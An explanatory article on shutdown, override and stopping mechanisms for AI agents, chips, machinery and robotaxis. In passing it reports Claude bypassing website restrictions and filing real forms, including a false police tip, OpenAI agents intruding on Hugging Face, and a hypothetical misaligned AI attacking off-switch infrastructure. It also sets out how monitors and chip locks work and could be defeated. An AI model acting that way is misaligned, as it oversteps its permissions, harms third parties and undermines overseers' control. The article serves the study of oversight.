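# Shutdown and override mechanisms in deployed AI systems

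## What it means to stop or override an AI system

A shutdown mechanism lets a person, or a device acting for a person, end or suspend a machine's operation. An override mechanism lets someone replace or disregard one of a machine's decisions while the machine keeps running. Both are older than computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an 1893 statute in which the United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engine driver could control a train's speed. AI systems now drive cars, run cooling plants, score welfare claims and carry out office work through software, and the people around them also need ways to halt or overrule them. There are at least six ways to do this, and they leave the system and whatever depends on it in quite different conditions, though the popular names "off switch" and "kill switch" suggest a single act with a single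 result.

### Stop, pause, override, rollback, restriction, withdrawal

An AI system might, for example, schedule the heating in an office building. It reads the weather forecast, the gas price and the room sensors, and sends settings to the boiler, pumps and valves. A caretaker monitors the system.

*Stopping* the heating scheduler ends its operation, and either an old thermostat takes over or the boiler holds the last setting it received. A *pause* is a stop with a planned restart, such as switching the scheduler off until four o'clock while a plumber drains a pipe. An *override* changes a single output. If the scheduler has set the conference room to 17 degrees, the caretaker can set it to 21 for the afternoon while the scheduler continues to control the rest of the building. *Rollback* returns the system to an earlier version or state, such as last week's timetable or the software before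 Friday's update. *Restriction* removes some functions and leaves others, so the scheduler may still recommend temperatures but can no longer fire the boiler. *Withdrawal from service*, the most far-reaching of these measures, means that the owner gives up the system altogether or the vendor removes it from every building it heats.

The term "override" is used in different senses. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes off-switches from "override protocols", but counts replacing either a single output or a whole harmful system as an override. Limiting the term to single outputs is more useful to a caretaker overseeing an automated heating scheduler. She still has to watch the scheduler after changing one temperature, but if she replaces it, she has to heat the building by other means.

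One product can allow several of these acts. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, combines a switch that shuts the AI component down immediately, a human expert who approves or overrides decisions before they take effect, and a fallback that returns the system to its state before a decision. A guard also keeps the AI component from running outside conditions that the designers set in advance. CSIRO notes that performance depends on the other components once the AI is off, and that repeatedly switching the AI on and off may harm the performance of a real-time system. Rollback also can't undo physical effects, such as gas already burnt, because it only restores the system's settings.

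### Interventions after which the system resumes

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes intervening in an automated system from stopping it. An emergency stop terminates the process, and restarting it may be slow and awkward. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, while the system stays active in the background. The system resumes its usual behaviour when the person hands back control or a set period runs out. One of Herrmann's everyday examples is the "party mode" of a heating system, which someone could use to get one warm afternoon without shutting the system down.

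Herrmann's main case is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the highway close in front, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off where cars join, and sometimes forget to switch it back on, which brings back the risk of the rear-end collisions the assistant is meant to prevent. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time and signals when it is active again, so that drivers do not have to remember to switch it back on.

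Expense and delay matter here as much as forgetfulness. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it may cause an expensive interruption and a long restart. They let the process run instead, or they resort to workarounds, which are ways of getting the task done that the designers did not plan and may not allow. In the office building, a workaround is opening a window in January or putting a desk lamp next to the temperature sensor. The scheduler then works from false readings, and no log shows that anyone was dissatisfied. The argument is plausible, but Herrmann supports it with examples rather than measurements. He concedes that complete intervention interfaces do not yet exist, which makes the idea hard to test.

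Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they need. The lowest level is interrupting the system for a while, followed by taking over its controls in detail and then temporarily changing a threshold or rule. The higher levels are changes made as an experiment, changes that take effect only at some future time, and interventions in several linked processes at once, such as delaying various energy-hungry jobs in a house until the sun is back. If a caretaker has to make the same change every Monday, the timetable is wrong and needs a lasting correction, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration. He therefore wants systems to record interventions and users to note why they intervened.

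Automatic resumption makes an intervention less disruptive, but an emergency stop must not have it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that releasing an emergency stop device only permit a restart, not cause one. Otherwise, a worker who reset the button could start a press while a colleague's hand was in it. The regulation also requires that emergency stops back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

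### Stop categories and fail-safe design

Machine builders had to decide long ago what should happen to the power during a stop. Their common reference is IEC 60204-1, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose sixth edition, IEC (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines that nobody carries by hand while they work. The standard distinguishes three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for robot arms:

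- Category 0 removes the power immediately. The machine comes to rest however friction, gravity and its brakes allow.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, and removes it afterwards.
- Category 2 is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on.

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used in an emergency, while category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. This is because a machine that still has power can move again after a fault or a stray command. The European Union's rules address this risk by requiring the machine's control system to monitor and maintain the stopped condition when a stop leaves the power on.

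A boiler can illustrate the three stop categories. Category 0 is like throwing the main breaker, because the burner and pump shut off together and the hot metal keeps heating water that no longer moves. Category 1 is like shutting off the burner first, letting the pump carry away the remaining heat for a few minutes, and then cutting the power. Category 2 is like shutting off the burner but leaving the boiler ready to fire again. Closing the scheduling software fits none of these categories, since the boiler may keep burning.

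Cutting the power does not guarantee safety. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, warns in its manual chapter *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that energy can remain in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders, and that robot arms can drop on a worker when hydraulic pressure fails. The European Union lets some circuits stay connected when a machine is isolated from its power supply, for instance to hold parts in place or to protect information.

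A stop button also needs a person to press it and a working connection. Fail-safe design covers cases where either is missing by making loss of power or signal put the system into a safe state, in which it causes no further harm and people can leave it alone. For example, a spring can push a valve shut while an electrical signal holds it open, so the valve closes if the cable breaks. Perez notes that many chemical plants work this way as a matter of industry practice, although the relevant standard doesn't require it. Similarly, an industrial robot with a hand-held enabling device moves only while the operator holds the device in its middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person may do either.

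Fail-safe design depends on someone having worked out which state is safe. A fuel valve that springs shut when the control signal is lost protects an office building from overheating, but in a hard frost the unheated building's pipes may burst. The designer would therefore also want a simple frost thermostat that works without the AI. European Union rules also prohibit machines from starting unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns. The spring-loaded valve protects against a missing signal but not against a false one. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

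### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

Suppose the owner replaces the scheduler, which only sets temperatures, with an AI agent. Song and colleagues define an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The new agent still sets temperatures, but it also buys gas, books the boiler engineer and writes to the tenants.

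Such an agent has four parts that matter for stopping it. The *model* turns inputs into outputs, which here are text. The *agent program* is ordinary software that reads the model's output and carries out the requests in it. *Tools* are what the program can use, such as the boiler controls, a web browser or an email service. *Credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that give the program access to the tools. When the model "sends an email", it produces only a request, as Perez stresses; the email goes out only if the program has an account and executes the request. Likewise, if a model writes that it will not be switched off, those words have no effect until a program acts on them, and a human can halt that program by conventional means, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

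This helpfully corrects the picture of a machine fighting for control of its own off switch, but only if, as Perez also says, the agent cannot alter, disable or get around the controls. An agent with permission to issue itself new passwords can get around them. Revoking a password also does not cancel a gas order that went out on Friday. The possible stopping points, from the model down to the power supply, differ in what they leave running.

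Stopping or overriding an AI system can involve or affect several parties. The *provider* develops the system or model and supplies it. The agent in the basement may have two providers, one for the model and one for the product around it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use, here the property company. The *operator*, here the caretaker, runs and watches it from day to day. *Users* give it instructions, such as a tenant who asks for a warmer office. An *affected person* experiences the system's effects but may never use it, such as a visitor in a cold waiting room. The *regulator* is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules. Often another company, which Perez calls the infrastructure operator, runs the computers.

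### Four questions about any stop

Perez's central claim is that a stop is as much an institutional practice as a device, and that a button alone leaves most of that practice undefined. He asks four questions of any arrangement: what people can stop, where, how fast and at what risk; who has the recognised right to stop it; what evidence justifies stopping it; and whose knowledge counts in making or disputing the decision. He compares three older technologies with AI agents on each question.

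| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can one stop? | The whole machine, at once and mostly safely | The plant, in a set order; an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | A train, in coordination with the rest of the network | Separate parts; halting one may leave others running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise alarms; drivers and controllers check them and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control a part, none the whole |
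| On what evidence? | A visible hazard | Thresholds that experts fix in advance | Triggers in rulebooks, different for each role | Mostly the firm's own judgement; the system may corrupt the evidence |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | That of certified experts and officials | That of passengers and professionals alike | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

The last column applies to large agents whose parts belong to different companies. A heating scheduler that runs on one computer in the basement is more like the escalator, because the caretaker can see it, reach it and unplug it.

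In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them. The order called for a restriction, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages that ended on July 1. The company had the technical means to cut off access. The dispute, in Perez's reading, was over who should hold the authority, what evidence was enough, and who had the last word on whether the models were safe. He argues that the European Union's demand for a stop button in high-risk AI systems leaves similar questions open.

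However an institution answers the four questions, people may fail to stop a system when they should, or stop it needlessly. Both can happen with an escalator. Before dawn on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee came. The man died ten days later. A prankster who presses the same button can also injure people, because the escalator stops at once and can throw riders off their feet.

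Measures that reduce mistaken stops tend to increase failures to stop when needed, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Engineers can reduce this conflict by making stops less harmful, as they do with the "glide stop", which slows an escalator gently for ordinary halts. Herrmann's interventions have a similar aim. A caretaker who can resume the heating at once has less reason to hesitate and does less damage if she was mistaken. Boston's transit authority began reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

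## Where a stop can be placed and what it leaves running

Suppose that by four o'clock on a Friday the property company's agent has sent three orders, for gas, a circulation pump and a box of radiator valves. Two more, for a second pump and a water softener, are queued to go out at five. The model has already written the text of both, so the agent program can send them through the company's purchasing account without calling the model again. The caretaker now discovers that a broken sensor caused all five orders, and she wants to stop the agent. Someone could do this at six points, but she can reach only a few of them herself.

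| Stopping point | Who controls it | How fast and how selective | The two queued orders | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Provider of the model or of the agent product | At once; a single request | Caught only if the check comes right before sending | The agent's other work |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer, or the company behind the service | Within minutes; one account or tool | Caught | The model, the program and its other tools |
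| Server running the agent program | Deployer or its cloud company | Within minutes; one agent, on some platforms all of them | Caught, until someone restarts the program with its old queue | The model, for other customers; the boiler, on its last setting |
| Servers running the model | Provider of the model | Minutes to hours; one customer or everyone | Not caught | The program and its queue |
| Processors | Data-centre owner; in some proposals, a licensing authority | At once by disconnection, perhaps days by expiry of a licence; everything the chip computes | Not caught | The program, on other machines; the same model on other chips |
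| Power supply | Owner of the building or data centre | At once, if the backup power goes too; everything on the circuit | Caught at the program's server, not at the model's | Everything elsewhere |

No stop in the table cancels the three orders already sent. Someone has to call the suppliers to cancel them, and there may be a fee or it may be too late. If the company stops the agent by revoking a login it shares with staff, the staff also lose their quickest way to cancel the orders, which is a good reason to give an agent its own credential.

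The table also assumes that the agent program keeps the queue on its own server. If the program had already sent both orders to the supplier with an instruction to process them at five, they would be on the supplier's computers, and none of the six stops would affect them.

### Blocking a request or closing an account

The earliest stop is at the model's output, where a separate program can examine each request and refuse to pass it on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post, describes such a check for the environments where the company tests its models. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

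A filter is faster and more selective than any other stop, but it stops only what its designers built it to recognise. Ordering an unneeded water softener does not resemble an escape attempt, so the filter would let both queued orders through. A filter that checked the orders when the model produced them at three o'clock would not check them again at five. One placed directly before the tool call, as Anthropic's is, could still block them.

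OpenAI's arrangement takes longer because it involves its staff. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor follows an agent's written reasoning and alerts employees, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic if nobody resolves the alert in that time. On either account, an alert at 4:40 could come too late for the queued orders, because the pause might not happen until 5:10.

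The next stopping point is the connection between the agent program and the outside world, where the deployer can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a network link. Axios describes a commercial product for this, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, the vendor, says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This kind of stop requires a complete list of the agent's credentials. If the deployer blocks the caretaker's agent from the purchasing account but overlooks its email access, the agent could still order a pump by writing to the supplier.

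The company whose systems an agent connects to can also stop the traffic, without help from the agent's operator. Perez recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing its source.

In October 2026, Anthropic placed a stop at the connection between its own models and the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026), says the cut covers all of these evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The models kept running, and tests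 that do not need the live web could continue.

The advantage of cutting a connection over filtering is that nobody has to foresee which requests will do harm. But cutting it blocks harmless look-ups along with harmful forms, and a test without the live web reveals less about how a model behaves on it. The suspension, as both reports describe it, also does not cover internal use, where some of the conduct occurred. Like the caretaker's first three orders, the forms that Claude had already submitted stayed submitted, including a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

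### Halting the program or withdrawing the model

Halting the agent program stops the whole agent, whatever accounts it can use. The deployer can close the program on its own server or ask its cloud company to do so. This holds back queued orders but does not delete them. If the queue is on the server's disk, the program may send two overdue orders at once when an employee restarts it on Monday. Many servers also restart a crashed program automatically, which is unwanted here. Halting the program also stops the agent from controlling the building's heating, along with its purchasing.

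Whether the caretaker can halt the program from her own screen depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 prominent agents it covered at the end of 2025. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop even though they carry out tasks autonomously. On business platforms, the only options were sometimes to stop all agents or take down the deployment. A caretaker on such a platform could not halt the purchases without also halting, for example, the agent that answers tenants' letters.

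A stop button is of little use to someone who cannot see what the agent is doing. Ten of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions and the model's reasoning, and six summarized the reasoning without giving details of the tools. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Three agents for software developers asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. If an agent like these four had treated the five orders as payments, it would have asked a human to approve each one before placing it, which would have helped with the first three as well. By contrast, users of five agents could not easily intervene between giving the instruction and getting the result.

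Staufer and colleagues based these figures on what companies had published. They invited the companies to send corrections, but only four sent substantive comments, and they did not test whether any stop worked. A product may therefore have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention, and a documented stop may fail or act more slowly than the user expects. Still, a deployer choosing between products has little else to go on, and for a third of these products the documentation described no stop or gave no clear answer.

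The servers that run the model are one level further from the caretaker. Their owner, usually the provider or a cloud company working for it, can refuse requests from one customer or take the model offline for all of them. The owner can act fairly quickly. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of the two models it withdrew in June 2026.

This much larger stop doesn't prevent the queued orders from being sent, though. The text of both orders is already on the agent program's server, and the program sends them at five whether or not the model is running. A designer could change this by having the program request a final confirmation from the model before each purchase and withhold the order if it receives no response.

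A stop at the model's servers can also disable unrelated products without keeping the intended agent stopped. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a provider that withdraws one model may disable many companies' products at once. Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose between models from different providers. With such a product, the property company could switch to another model and have the agent running again by half past four, with the sensor still broken.

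### Processors that need a licence to run

Large models run on specialised chips, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect these one at a time. Several researchers want to build a switch into the chip, so that it can be stopped even if the owner refuses to cooperate or the chip has been stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design. A chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place cannot receive an "off" signal, so in this design the chip is off by default and works only while it has a current licence. The licence's digital signature plays the same role as the electric current that holds a spring-loaded valve open.

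Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that Petrie calls security blocks. A block controls some simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and it keeps a count of the operations it may still perform. It works as follows:

1. The count starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes this on to a licensing authority.
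3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its wiring and, if the two match, adds a fixed amount to its count.
5. Each operation takes one off the count. At zero the function stops, and a chip that can no longer add or route data properly is useless.

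The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because the block accepts only a licence made for the number it has just generated.

The blocks take up little chip area. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. The large number of blocks also makes the lock hard to break. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them, and do the same on every other chip, whereas in computer security finding one gap is usually enough. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that aims to unlock 10,000 chips or more.

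Most of the security objections concern things outside the chip. Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would require several independent parties to sign together. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, so he would also keep encrypted backups in different places, though each backup slightly increases the risk of theft. Someone could also tamper with the chips during design or manufacture, which Petrie would try to detect by auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Quantum computers might one day forge the signatures, so he would add blocks that use other methods, some without any cryptography.

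Data-centre operators who keep machines offline to prevent leaks may not like that about 10 kilobytes of the random numbers must leave the building. A flaw in the blocks could also lock out lawful users. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises the possibility that an AI system with aims its makers did not intend could break into an off-switch's infrastructure and shut down other AI systems.

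In Hall (2026), *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests a chip that needs a new message every minute, in effect a one-minute licence. Withholding the message would stop the chip almost at once, but a two-minute network failure would also stop it, along with every other chip that relies on the same connection. Petrie prefers licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair the connection or to carry licences in on a storage device. However, an unauthorised user could also keep using the chip for days, and the caretaker, who has an hour, could not stop it in time by withholding a licence.

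Petrie's switch would also not be selective enough for her. In the basic design, a licence covers everything the chip computes, so the authority could not halt a heating agent without also halting the translation service that shares the chip. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or tasks only as future work. His switch is meant for large numbers of stolen and diverted chips, so it would be unfair to judge it as a way to stop one agent.

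Assessments differ on how close chip-based controls are to being usable. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips with an "operating license" in 2024. The think tank said that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic. They rate monitoring and restriction through chip hardware as low in technological readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists, but see no technical obstacle to controls at the data-centre level. Their estimates are preliminary, but they want governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have no obvious reason to understate the technology's readiness. The two assessments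 may also concern different kinds of chip lock, since a simple one is much easier to make than one that can withstand attacks by a well-funded laboratory.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar ranking. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account or limit its access to chips, while enforcement inside the hardware remains largely theoretical. But a suspended customer can move to a cloud company in a country with laxer rules or buy its own machines. An off-switch in the chip is meant to prevent such evasion. It would take effect slowly, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, as Petrie concedes, and even longer to replace older ones, which would keep working without a licence.

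### Pulling the plug

Cutting the power to a local system needs no new technology. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tells Hall. He calls doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. One reason is that the most capable systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Defenders also need to know where a system is running before they can isolate it. Even then, data centres have batteries and generators so that a cut cable does not stop them.

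If the caretaker unplugs the basement server at four o'clock, the agent program stops and both orders stay in the queue, though the sudden loss of power may leave other work half done. Unplugging the data centre that runs the model, possibly on another continent, would cut off everyone who relies on it, and the basement server would still send the orders at five.

### Models that anyone can download

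Once a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, it can no longer stop every copy. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy the weights and run the model without asking. The provider can delete the files from its website and urge users to delete theirs, but the remaining copies keep working, and the provider may not know where they are. Barnett and colleagues consider it very challenging to prevent the use of a powerful model once its weights have reached the public or malicious actors. Ansari's point about customers with their own machines also applies here, because a cloud company cannot suspend a computer it does not host.

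Whoever runs the copy controls the other stopping points. If the property company downloads a model for its heating agent, the caretaker is arguably better off than before, because the program, the model and the plug are all in one building. The company is also protected from a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, since no provider can switch off its copy. If a criminal downloads the same model, the people who want to stop the criminal's agent don't control the model, the program or the plug. Banks, shops and network companies can still refuse the agent's traffic at the other end of the connection, and the only other option is to search for the machine.

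Barnett and colleagues list two technical ways to keep some control over leaked or published models. A developer could make a model that runs only on particular hardware, or one that resists users' attempts to unlock dangerous abilities through further training. They rate both low in readiness. They rate restricting the release of dangerous models high, because it requires no technology. Barnett and Scher ask how widely a model must spread before an off-switch becomes infeasible, and suggest using the answer as a warning line for further releases. They pose this as a research question and do not say where the line would be.

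### Choosing a stop for an incident

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes both narrow and broad actions at every level of intervention, from physical infrastructure up to software and networks. On a network, an operator can block one address for a while or sever the links between many. In a data centre, the owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Stops therefore become broader only roughly in the order of the table at the start, which runs from the model's output down to the power supply. Broader actions are likely to disrupt more unrelated work. Each level also has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the switch, which need not be the company that developed or owns the AI system.

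Different incidents therefore need different stops. When a malicious customer misuses a commercial model, the people responsible can block the customer's network address, restrict access to the model, block the agent program or disconnect chips. These stops are fairly narrow because someone knows who the customer is. An agent that has left its contained environment without its deployer noticing is harder to stop, because nobody can yet say which machines or accounts matter. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that this may take a combination of broader stops and more coordination between their owners, and they think a serious enough incident may justify the additional disruption.

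In their view, anyone who orders a stop should be able to say where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop worked. The caretaker can answer most of this. The orders come from one agent, and revoking its purchasing credential is the least disruptive stop that catches both orders in the queue. To verify the stop, she only needs to check the list of orders shortly after five. Reaching the owner of the switch is more likely to be difficult, because the person who can revoke the credential works in another department and may have gone home by ten past four on a Friday.

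## What state a stopped system is left in

Once the agent can no longer use the purchasing account, the caretaker can go home, because nothing in the stopped agent is hot, moving or under pressure. Many other systems can't be left unattended after they stop. A stopped machine can still be in an unsafe state, either because it is still doing harm or because it will not stay harmless unattended.

Perez explains that a running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and that an abrupt halt may release them all at once. Suppose a pump circulates cooling water around a reactor whose contents give off heat. If an operator cuts all the power, the feed and the cooling both stop, but the material already inside keeps reacting and gets hotter. She should close the feed first, keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down, then lower the pressure, and stop the pump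 last. If she misses an alarm, automatic valves should shut the process down, and relief valves and thick walls provide further protection if those valves fail. American law also allows for an orderly sequence. When a court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order may not exclude the people needed to end the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

### A train that was stopped but not secured

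On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer had set seven hand brakes, and the locomotives' air brakes were also holding the train. The air brakes needed a compressor on the one engine still running. The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train alone, but the engineer tested them with the air brakes still on, so the test could not show that seven were too few. The board concluded that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes and perhaps as many as 26.

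Then the running engine caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, in keeping with the railway's instructions. This put out the fire but also stopped the compressor. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives, and he and the firefighters left soon afterwards. Air leaked from the brakes until the train began to roll just before one in the morning. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

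The train's fail-safe was its automatic brakes, which come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops. But the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger them.

Switching off the engine was a sensible response to a fire, but it also removed something the brakes depended on. Software can have similar hidden dependencies. If the heating agent keeps the building's frost protection on by renewing a command every hour, halting the agent at four o'clock seems harmless at first, but the protection turns off when the last command expires that evening.

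### The minimal risk condition of a driverless car

A driverless car has to reach a safe state in traffic, with nobody inside to take over. The industry calls this state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates the requirement. SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

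A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed how much can go wrong before a system reaches its final stopped state. The robotaxi company Cruise and its parent General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

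Exponent traced this second movement to two errors. The car's software was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over to the outermost lane after a less severe side collision. It calculated the point of impact using tracking data from just before the collision, when the laser sensors detected little more than the woman's raised leg, and wrongly placed her at the car's side. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a better place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault detection, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

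Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait for a human before it moves. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. He suspects that public anger about earlier robotaxis that had stalled and blocked streets contributed to this design. He also advises readers to assume that both parts of the investigation present Cruise as favorably as possible. Even so, Exponent says that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. After the final stop, standing still was the right state, and the emergency crew asked the remote assistants to keep the car in place while they freed the woman.

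### When a whole fleet stops at once

A system that stops and waits for a human depends on someone answering. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in already jammed streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected cellular networks.

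SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Waymo gave no figure in its own account. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

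Suppose ten operators each need one minute to handle a car's request. If 600 requests arrive over a day, hardly any car waits, but if all 600 arrive together, the last car waits an hour. Other drivers can steer around a single car stopped at a junction, so its designers may reasonably count it as being in a minimal risk condition. That judgement fails when one cause stops hundreds of cars, because they block the streets that people coming to help need.

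Waymo ended the jam with something like the chemical plant's ordered shutdown. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also leaves more decisions to the software, and Cruise's trouble began with a decision its software made. A design can treat the two cases differently, because there is a much stronger reason for a car to wait when it may have hit a person than when it is at a dark traffic light.

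California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, which the state approved in April 2026, require a driverless car to leave an emergency zone that officials have marked out rather than simply stop there, Automotive Fleet reports. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

### Taking the cars off the freeway

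Waymo's fleet-wide halts in 2026 restricted the cars but left them in service. In June the company kept its robotaxis off freeways after 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The restriction was to last until the cars received a software update, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026).

The cars returned to the freeways, and on November 5 three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents at the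 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, which the order did not cover. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto 2026) lists five areas that had offered freeway driving, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

A car can comply with the restriction by taking another route, so no passenger is left stranded in a traffic lane. The restriction also keeps cars off the roads where a minimal risk condition is hardest to reach, since a car that stops in a fast lane is in danger of being hit from behind. But it does little about the fault itself, because the cars still encounter construction zones on city streets, though at lower speeds.

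### A transfer halted halfway

A software agent, like the car that stops in the wrong place, can be stopped at a bad point in its task. Suppose the property company's agent is moving $4,000 from the main account, which holds $10,000, to a repair account at another bank, which holds $1,000. The agent debits the main account and then credits the repair account. The caretaker's stop arrives between the two steps, when the $4,000 has left the main account but hasn't reached the repair account.

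| What the program does | Main account | Repair account | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts immediately | $6,000 | $1,000 | Find the missing $4,000 |
| Finishes the transfer, then halts | $6,000 | $5,000 | Nothing, if the transfer was right |
| Reverses the debit, then halts | $10,000 | $1,000 | Decide whether to make the transfer later |

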